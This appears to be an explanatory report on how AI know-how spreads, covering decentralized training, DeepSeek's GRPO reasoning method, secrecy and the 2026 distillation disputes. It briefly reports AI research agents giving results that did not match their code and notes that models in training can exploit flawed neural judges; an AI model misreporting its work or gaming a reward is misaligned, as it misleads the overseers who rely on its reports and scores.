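In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs spread across the internet used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest frontier models. It also found that the compute used in these internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

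Newer figures suggest that the gap isn't closing that quickly. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had 15 months earlier. That is growth of about fivefold a year, the same rate as at the frontier. GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have used about 2,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, and a larger one may follow. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes plans for one.

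The size of such a training run depends mainly on how many chips the network could attract. Epoch AI looks at two precedents. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers for research on proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. At that speed, a network could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, six times as many as DeepSeek-V3 needed. The network that maintains the cryptocurrency Bitcoin uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same investment in AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, more than GPT-6 Astra took. But Bitcoin pays the owners of its computers, and an AI network would need a similar source of income to attract as much investment. Epoch AI concludes that internet training is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

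Adding sites also makes training less efficient. Drawing on *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If each further eightfold increase costs as much again, a run with M sites needs

1.5^(log₈ M)

times the compute of a conventional run. That is about 1.8 times for 20 sites and six times for 10,000. The extrapolation to thousands of sites is uncertain, and Google's team found that its newer method compares better with conventional training as models grow.

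The method also saves little money at present. A conventional run with the compute of Covenant-72B would cost about $660,000, assuming two dollars per chip-hour and the speed Meta achieved. A small company could rent a cluster for that amount. Pooling chips makes more sense for universities and volunteers who already have some, or for a run too large for any one participant to afford.

The members of such a group also have to keep cooperating for months. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 after a dispute over how the network was governed, according to Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit*.

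### What changes for regulators

Spreading a training run across many sites makes it harder to notice but does not change its legal status, because a compute threshold counts all the operations in a run, wherever the chips are. A regulator who looks for unusual power use, asks cloud companies about their largest customers or keeps a register of chip clusters will learn less if developers can train powerful models at many small sites. Researchers see a risk that some developers could use distributed training to avoid oversight.

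Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* expects decentralized training methods to keep improving because nearly everyone in AI research would benefit. Large companies could combine their data centres, universities could pool their few hundred GPUs, and Chinese developers could make better use of scarce chips.

This argument is convincing about the research, but even with better methods, developers still have to get the chips. A distributed run needs at least as many operations as a conventional one, and usually more. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) therefore argues that export controls remain relevant even if the trend undermines other assumptions of compute governance. It also identifies benefits of distributed training, such as access to data that its owners want to keep private and less concentration of power in a few companies.

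Open projects like Covenant-72B are also easy to find, because they have to recruit participants in public. It would be harder for a regulator to act against one, because nobody owns all the chips and the run can continue when participants leave. In DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, every site also holds a complete copy of the model, so dozens of people may have the weights before the developer decides whether to release them. Another company, Pluralis Research, divides the model between participants, so none of them needs to hold all of it. Covenant AI published its weights, including intermediate versions, for anyone to download.

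Even a network that never catches up with the frontier could eventually train a model with today's frontier abilities. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a run the size of Covenant-72B could match GPT-6 Astra in about 3.3 years. If it falls threefold a year, that would take about 6.9 years. These times would be shorter if the networks grow, but the weak know-how evident in Covenant-72B would lengthen them. Rules that depend on finding large sites will therefore probably work for frontier models for several more years, but become less reliable for older abilities that are still dangerous.

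## How the training method for reasoning models became public

Leading developers can keep their methods secret to protect the know-how that Covenant AI lacked. The training method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is a good test of how long a valuable secret lasts. OpenAI announced the reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without publishing its training method. Four months later, DeepSeek published a method that gave similar results.

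### What OpenAI revealed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that reinforcement learning trained o1 to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the best American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o solved 12%. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't say which problems it trained o1 on, how it scored o1's attempts or how much compute the training took. OpenAI's (2024) system card for o1, a report on the model's safety, describes the training in equally general terms.

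OpenAI also hid the full chain of thought from users and gave "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* discussed these hidden reasoning tokens, which customers paid for but could not read.

Rivals still learned that the approach worked. OpenAI's charts showed o1 improving steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time per question. This gave even a company like Meta, which had largely avoided reinforcement learning, good reason to spend heavily on both.

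### The method behind DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released two reasoning models in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the simpler one, R1-Zero, started from the pre-trained version of DeepSeek-V3 and learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone.

The training software gives the model a mathematics, programming or logic question with a checkable answer. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer. For a mathematics problem, the software compares the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem it runs the model's code on tests. The software rewards the model for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The content of the reasoning doesn't affect the reward, so nobody has to write worked solutions. DeepSeek chose not to use another neural network to judge the answers, because a model in training can find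 answers that such a network wrongly scores as good.

The software then has to work out how strongly to encourage or discourage each answer. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict how well the answers will do. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), saves that expense by sampling several answers to the same question and comparing each with the group's average:

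Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, m is the average reward in the group, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose the model tries a problem four times and gets it right once. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, then m is 0.25 and s is 0.43.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Score (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (correct) | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
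| Second (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Third (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Fourth (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The software adjusts the weights to make the first answer and the reasoning that led to it more likely, and the other three answers less likely. If two of the four answers were correct, they would score 1 each and the wrong ones −1, so a correct answer counts for more when it is rare. If all four were correct, or all wrong, every score would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. A developer therefore needs many problems that its model solves only some of the time.

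GRPO also has two safeguards against overly large adjustments. The first removes any benefit from changing an answer's likelihood by more than a set proportion in one update. The second penalizes drift from an earlier copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

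### What the training achieved and cost

On the AIME, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. Some of the text that DeepSeek-V3 learned from was written after the exam, so the model may have seen solutions to it. But R1-Zero also solved 88% of the problems from a Chinese olympiad held after DeepSeek had finished collecting that text, compared with 43% for DeepSeek-V3. Most of the gain is therefore probably real.

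Some of R1-Zero's improvement came from longer answers, which cost more each time someone uses the model. Its chains of thought grew to thousands of tokens during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Performance jumped when DeepSeek raised the limit on answer length from about 33,000 tokens to about 66,000.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the second model, R1, DeepSeek added fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples and further reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, reports that R1 scored 83% on a test of following instructions, compared with 47% for R1-Zero. But R1's AIME score was only two points higher, at 79.8%, and it did slightly worse on the science questions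 of GPQA Diamond. A group that wanted a model only for hard technical problems could have stopped at R1-Zero.

DeepSeek published the cost in September 2025, again assuming two dollars per chip-hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

This cost is in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on the underlying model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The total also excludes salaries and trial runs on a smaller model. Even so, teaching DeepSeek-V3 to reason took only about 5% as many chip-hours as its initial training.

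DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800s for a little over eight days. That is fewer chips than the American remote access rule of 2026 covers, since the rule starts to apply at about 760 H100s, which calculate as fast as H800s. Chip controls therefore do little to keep this method from a developer that already has a good pre-trained model.

### Cheap replications

Within days of R1's release, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and several colleagues repeated the method on a tiny scale. In a project called TinyZero, they trained a three-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For less than $30 of computing, the model learned to try combinations and check its own work. A model with half a billion parameters learned only to guess. TinyZero reproduced the basic effect on a single puzzle, but not R1-Zero's general ability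 in mathematics and programming.

Two larger attempts followed in March 2025. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Zichen Liu and colleagues reported training a seven-billion-parameter model to score 43% on the AIME in 27 hours on eight A100s, or about $430 at two dollars per chip-hour. A team from the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained a 32-billion-parameter model, a size for which DeepSeek had reported 47% on the AIME. Their first attempt with GRPO reached only 30%. The team reached 50% after several changes, including discarding questions that the model always or never answered correctly. DeepSeek's January paper had evidently left out important details. The ByteDance team published its fixes, with code and data, under the name DAPO.

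All three projects began with open-weight models from the Qwen2.5 series, which the Chinese company Alibaba had already pre-trained at far greater expense. DeepSeek's paper made it cheap to add reasoning to a good model without reducing the cost of pre-training one. The use of Qwen models also makes the results harder to interpret. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded one Qwen model at random, and its score on a mathematics test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the rewards were correct. Random rewards did little for models from other developers. Some replications may therefore have mostly brought out skills that the Qwen models already had.

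The method also suits some subjects much better than others. Guo and colleagues conclude that it needs hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent speed-up in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically. The method suits hacking, because a program can test whether an attack worked, but it suits biological weapons less well, since checking a design usually takes laboratory work.

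### How know-how travels

Readers of a paper may still have to find out for themselves how to make its method work, as the ByteDance team did. Published code saves them much of that effort. For example, Pan's team built TinyZero on an open-source training library from ByteDance, so it did not have to write the reinforcement-learning software itself.

Employees who leave take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. In June 2025, Meta hired Trapit Bansal, who had worked on o1 at OpenAI. California law makes such moves hard to prevent because it voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. DeepSeek's researchers have moved too. By the time the peer-reviewed paper came out, its authors' new addresses included three Chinese universities, a Shanghai high school and the trading firm Citadel Securities in Hong Kong.

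Some know-how spreads through theft. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data-centre software for the benefit of China. Ding began copying the files in May 2022, and Google did not find out for about a year and a half.

Other developers may also make the same discovery independently. Moonshot released Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model trained with a similar method, on the same day as R1, and it scored 77.5% on the AIME. DeepSeek had described GRPO itself in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, and the Allen Institute for AI published a method for rewarding checkable answers in November 2024. Other large developers would probably have had the method within months even if DeepSeek had not published it. The publication mattered more to small groups, which could not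 have afforded to search for the method themselves.

### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems can now do part of that search. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results. It set eight research tasks, such as selecting pre-training data, and allowed up to 40 hours on one H100 for each attempt. A separate AI system wrote all the code for both the models and the 24 human experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

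This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, found that Anthropic is developing its models around twice as quickly as a year ago, according to AP (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times and adds that AI is probably responsible for most of the speed-up. METR also tests publicly available models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models are rapidly getting better at abilities relevant to AI research, and that their progress is becoming harder to measure.

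There is also evidence of weak judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *rTaste* (2026) cites studies in which AI research agents often failed to finish experiments or reported results that did not match their code. TasteVal's tasks had quick feedback and easily checked results, which probably made the models look better than they are.

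These weaknesses matter less to a follower than to a leader. Choosing a new direction is difficult, but a follower can often learn the right one from the leader's announcements. It then mainly needs to run many experiments with a clear measure of success. An AI system that anyone can rent could therefore help a follower rediscover a secret method without reading a paper about it, hiring a former employee of the leader or stealing it.

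If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model after about 25 months. If AI then doubled the speed of progress for everyone, the compute needed would fall by a factor of nine each year, and matching that model would take about 13 months. But if the leaders kept their best research systems to themselves, followers would gain less and the leaders would pull further ahead.

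### Attempts to hold know-how back

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest version, because it worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, while it and its partners looked for signs of misuse. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full model, which took about $50,000 of computing to train. OpenAI's delay had therefore given others about six months to prepare. The model turned out to do little harm, and OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

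Leaving methods out of technical reports has since become normal. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of GPT-4. The example of o1 suggests that such omissions delay other large developers by several months, and may delay small ones for longer if nobody else publishes the methods.

Companies can also limit what their own employees know. A developer can give each team access only to the methods it needs, log who copies files and keep the most valuable code on computers without an internet connection. These measures would have made Ding's copying harder, but they can't remove what a departing employee remembers, and they slow down research because people may unknowingly repeat what colleagues have already tried.

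China has gone further by limiting travel. In March 2025, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had had to hand over their passports. Such limits can keep staff from taking unpublished know-how abroad, but DeepSeek had already published R1's method. (China has since proposed controls on exports of some AI technologies.)

American export law has a large gap, because a company could publish a training method even if the government put that method on its control list. Explaining a listed method to a Chinese engineer in California could count as an export, but the rules exempt information that its owner makes freely available to the public, as well as most university research intended for publication. Congress could narrow the exemption, and some proposals for an international treaty would ban certain research altogether. But a ban on publishing in the United States would face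 a challenge under the constitutional protection of free speech, and it would not have applied to DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

### Nuclear physics and cryptography

Scientists and governments have argued about this before. In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission because he feared Germany would build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. American and British physicists later stopped, but by 1942 the lack of papers in their journals had helped convince the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov that the United States was working on a bomb. In 1979, the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together largely from public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Nuclear weapons have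 nevertheless spread slowly, largely because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make.

In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept the discovery secret until 1997, but the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976. The following year, an employee of the US National Security Agency warned that publishing such work could violate export law, but the researchers went ahead. Their methods became the basis of secure online payments, and open discussion helped others find and replace weak versions. When the mathematician Daniel Bernstein later challenged the export rules on encryption software, a federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the software's source code was protected speech. The court withdrew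 the decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government soon relaxed the rules.

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that secrecy works best when access to a scarce material is also controlled. For pre-training, that material would be chips. Adding reasoning to an open-weight model takes so few chips that the situation seems closer to cryptography, where methods stayed secret only until someone else thought of them.

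### Secrecy and its costs

Secrecy is easiest to justify when it gives someone time to fix a specific weakness. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that each had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与Anthropic加强最强模型管控，不公开密码学研究方法* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report, the companies informed the US government, restricted access to the results and decided not to publish their methods. They plan to move their own systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027.

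The cryptographer Bruce Schneier objected that security improves through disclosure and that other researchers could probably soon reproduce the results with AI systems that have no such restrictions. Nick Sullivan, another cryptographer, agreed that others might reproduce them but thought a delay would still give defenders time. Sullivan's argument is stronger in the short term because defenders know how to use that time. The public warning has already given attackers a clue, as o1's announcement did for OpenAI's rivals, and cryptographers are guessing which method is weak.

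No one can install a patch that makes reasoning models harmless. Keeping a general training method secret for a few months is therefore less useful than keeping a software flaw secret, unless a government or company has a plan for using that time.

Secrecy also slows safety research. Outside researchers could not read o1's full chain of thought, whereas anyone could study R1's reasoning and weights. OpenAI argued that hiding the unedited chain of thought would let it look for signs of manipulation without showing users unsuitable text. That helps OpenAI monitor its own model but doesn't help outside researchers. A company could solve much of this problem by letting selected researchers see the reasoning if they agree not to train on it.

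The public does not necessarily learn from such agreements how dangerous a model is. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for its assessment but kept the right to remove confidential information from what METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is also the reason for limiting the spread of know-how. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on removed evidence.

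The removed material included estimates of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, as well as recipes. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Without an outside reviewer, the public would have had only Anthropic's more reassuring account.

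Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned about trade secrets, have both sought significant control over what independent reviewers publish. Some warnings have reached the public only through the press, as in Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. A rule that let companies withhold training methods, but not test results, risk estimates or the speed of their progress, would protect most of the useful secrets while keeping less from the public.

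Such a rule would not answer the objection that secrecy concentrates power. If the leading companies kept their methods and best research systems to themselves, a few executives could control abilities that no rival or government had. DeepSeek's publication of R1 weakened such control, but it also gave the method to people who might misuse it. The objection is strongest when secrets last, because a method that rivals rediscover within four months gives its owner little lasting power.

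## Copying models by distillation

A developer that keeps its training methods secret still sells its model's answers, and competitors can learn from those. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. American companies and officials spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese developers of distilling American models.

### How distillation works

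The developer first collects questions of the kind it wants the student to answer well and sends them to the teacher. It then throws out the bad answers, which software can do automatically in mathematics and programming. Finally, it fine-tunes the student on the remaining questions and answers. The student predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time, as in pre-training. For a question x and an answer y of T tokens, the training software adjusts the student's weights to reduce

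L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the question and the answer so far. L would be zero if p were 1 for every token. If the answers include the teacher's chain of thought, the student also learns the steps that lead to a solution.

Distillation takes less compute than discovering the same behaviour by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. If it solves a certain type of problem once in 1,000 attempts and tries each problem 16 times, it will find a correct answer to only about 1.6% of the problems. By contrast, every distilled example contains the correct response, as *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) points out.

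### DeepSeek's experiment

*DeepSeek-R1* directly compares the two approaches, using two copies of the same open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek trained one copy by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps, with 512 attempts at each step. It fine-tuned the other, without reinforcement learning, on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated by a version of R1.

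| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The examples averaged 5,355 tokens each and totaled 4.3 billion. By the 6ND rule, training a 32-billion-parameter model on them three times takes about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would cost around $3,400 at two dollars per chip-hour and the speed Meta achieved. Creating the examples cost DeepSeek another $10,000. The student was this cheap only because Alibaba had already paid to pre-train Qwen and DeepSeek had already paid to develop R1.

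Distillation doesn't always have such a large advantage. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares DeepSeek's average scores, 71.6 for distillation and 58.5 for reinforcement learning, with the 60.7 and 58.9 that the French company Mistral got in a similar experiment. DeepSeek may also not have gotten the most out of reinforcement learning, since the ByteDance team later used it to reach 50% on the AIME with a model of the same size, though that is still far below the distilled model's 72.6%.

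A student model can also learn one skill without learning the others. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the AIME math exam, three times GPT-4o's score, but only 33.8% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, where GPT-4o scored 49.9%.

### Anthropic's counts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It accused a fourth in a June letter to two US senators, which The Standard reports said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

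| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Date of accusation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | June 2026 |

The operators linked to Alibaba mainly sought to copy Claude's abilities to do software engineering and carry out long tasks independently, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. They averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, a rate that would match the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment in about 30 hours. DeepSeek's own 150,000 exchanges with Claude were less than a fifth of the number of examples in that experiment.

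These counts are a poor measure of how much a student model learned. An AI system working on one programming task can make dozens of requests, and some of the exchanges may have been ordinary work. American agencies report, for example, that MiniMax also used Anthropic's programming tool to write its own software. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check most of its evidence.

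### The American advisory and China's replies

The US government took up the accusations in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, blamed the campaigns on actors based mostly in China. The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

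The dispute grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model, on 16 July. American officials accused the company of copying Anthropic's Fable model and threatened sanctions. China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and were a double standard, because American companies had distilled Chinese models too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the reply as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* and noted that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries.

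The ministry also pointed out that Chinese models appear very soon after the American ones they supposedly copy. A short interval suggests that the Chinese developer had finished pre-training before it could have seen the American model. But fine-tuning on a teacher's answers happens after pre-training and takes much less time. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

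On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published their own account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

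The advisory contains at least one timing error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, but GPT-5 came out that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the stated period.

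The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Buying that data would have cost little, since ten billion tokens cost $150,000 at an assumed price of $15 per million. The figure omits the far larger sum that American companies spent developing the models that produced the data.

### How much distillation explains

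Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industry (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. In an earlier review, Reuters found that Chinese military researchers were also using American models' outputs (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

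A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The second view fits the public evidence better. DeepSeek-V3 was cheap to train mainly because of its mixture-of-experts design, which nobody can copy from a model's answers. A few billion tokens from American models is also a tiny amount compared with the 14.8 trillion used in its pre-training. Such tokens matter much more in post-training, where 800,000 examples can turn an ordinary model into a good reasoner. Distillation therefore probably explains a large part of recent Chinese gains in programming and long tasks, but a much smaller part of the fall in training costs.

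Chinese developers seem to depend to some extent on answers from American models. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes recent delays at Z.ai and DeepSeek partly to tighter safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in a July 2026 statement on the company's website that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it or past it.

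The claim about a few months depends on how much compute distillation saves. If it cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of d, the follower's wait becomes

t = log(R/d) / log g

years, where R is the leader's advantage in compute and g is the yearly fall in the compute needed. With a tenfold disadvantage and a threefold yearly fall, the wait is 25 months without distillation and 13 months if distillation saves a factor of three. To get within four months, it would have to save a factor of about seven. Epoch AI's estimate that training on leaders' outputs narrows the gap "several-fold" allows for either. Since DeepSeek put its own model three to six months behind, Amodei's figure is plausible for tests of reasoning. It may be too short for other abilities. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 significantly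 weaker than other frontier models at cyber tasks.

DeepSeek's experiment gives some support to Amodei's other claim, that distillation can't take a follower past the leader. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored below R1 on the AIME (72.6% against 79.8%), GPQA Diamond (62.1% against 71.5%) and LiveCodeBench (57.2% against 65.9%). DeepSeek concluded that going further may take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. But the distilled model was much smaller than R1, so the experiment doesn't establish a limit for models the same size as their teachers.

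A student can also learn more than its teacher's usual performance would suggest. R1 solved 79.8% of AIME problems on an average attempt, but 90% at least once in 64 attempts. A developer who keeps only the correct answers can therefore train a student on problems that the teacher usually gets wrong. The developer can also combine teachers with different strengths, and can continue training the student after distillation with reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek expected to improve its students substantially.

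A follower with enough chips could therefore use distillation to catch up with the leader and then overtake it through its own training. Amodei's claim holds for a follower that lacks those chips, because the leader will have a new model by the time the follower has copied the old one. Anthropic makes a related argument for export controls, that copying at scale takes advanced chips. This is true at the frontier, but $3,400 worth of computing was enough to train DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model, and no chip control would prevent copying on that scale.

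### Remedies

OpenAI's terms of service restrict the use of its models' outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without permission. Either company can close the account of a customer who breaks its terms, or sue the customer for breach of contract. But an American court's judgment would be hard to enforce against a developer with no assets outside China.

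Account checks can stop more of the copying. Anthropic has tightened verification for some types of customer, looks for groups of accounts that behave alike, and shares warning signs with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. The three US agencies recommend similar measures to the whole industry. These checks are most likely to detect collection on the scale of millions of exchanges. The Shanghai researchers' 5,000 answers are no more than a small business might request in a week, so a small group that wants one narrow skill can probably go unnoticed. The checks also make access slower and less private for honest customers.

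Developers can also limit what a model reveals, as OpenAI did by hiding o1's full chain of thought. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) offers some evidence that this would help. It compares two equally accurate teachers, one of which had learned to reason more briefly. The student's accuracy was 58.96% with the ordinary teacher and 56.88% with the brief one. The difference is small, and the experiment used information about the teacher's preference for each token, which companies usually don't give customers. The Shanghai project also used o1's answers even though OpenAI hid the full reasoning. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic introduced further protections for its models' reasoning in October.

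The US agencies suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive, so that the answers are less useful for training. But a company might suspect the wrong customer, and a hospital or engineering firm could then receive worse answers without knowing it. A company therefore needs to be much more certain before altering answers than before closing an account, which the customer can contest.

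American law offers few ready ways to stop unauthorised distillation. Existing export controls don't cover it when done at scale, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports. Copyright is a poor fit because it doesn't protect text without a human author, and a company may struggle to argue that answers it sells to the public are trade secrets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which would stop a company from getting many American goods without a government licence. Zhou found that the government had listed no company over distillation as of October. Such threats matter most to large companies with business abroad. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official.

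### An ordinary technique

Lawmakers can't simply ban distillation, because nearly every large developer uses it. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that frontier companies routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Kratsios has said it plays "a vital role" in open innovation, and objects only to large-scale, covert copying of proprietary technology. Whether distillation is acceptable therefore depends on permission, secrecy and scale, which regulators can't determine by examining the finished student model. Even the agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and build on.

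Open-weight teachers also limit what any remedy can achieve, because anyone can run R1 on their own chips, collect its full reasoning and train a student on it without opening an account. Restrictions on hosted models can still delay the copying of the newest abilities. They can also delay small groups that wait for a Chinese developer to copy an ability and publish the weights.

Amodei and the technology companies that signed July's open letter on open-weight models agree that targeted legal and commercial measures should deal with distillation. A law could require anyone distilling a model to get permission from its developer, which would be clearer than a rule about scale. But it would also let the leading companies decide who may use their models' answers to compete with them. A narrower law against using fraudulent accounts to collect answers would avoid this problem, though it would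 not stop a customer who signs up honestly and then breaks the terms.

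## The gpt-oss release and the dispute over open weights

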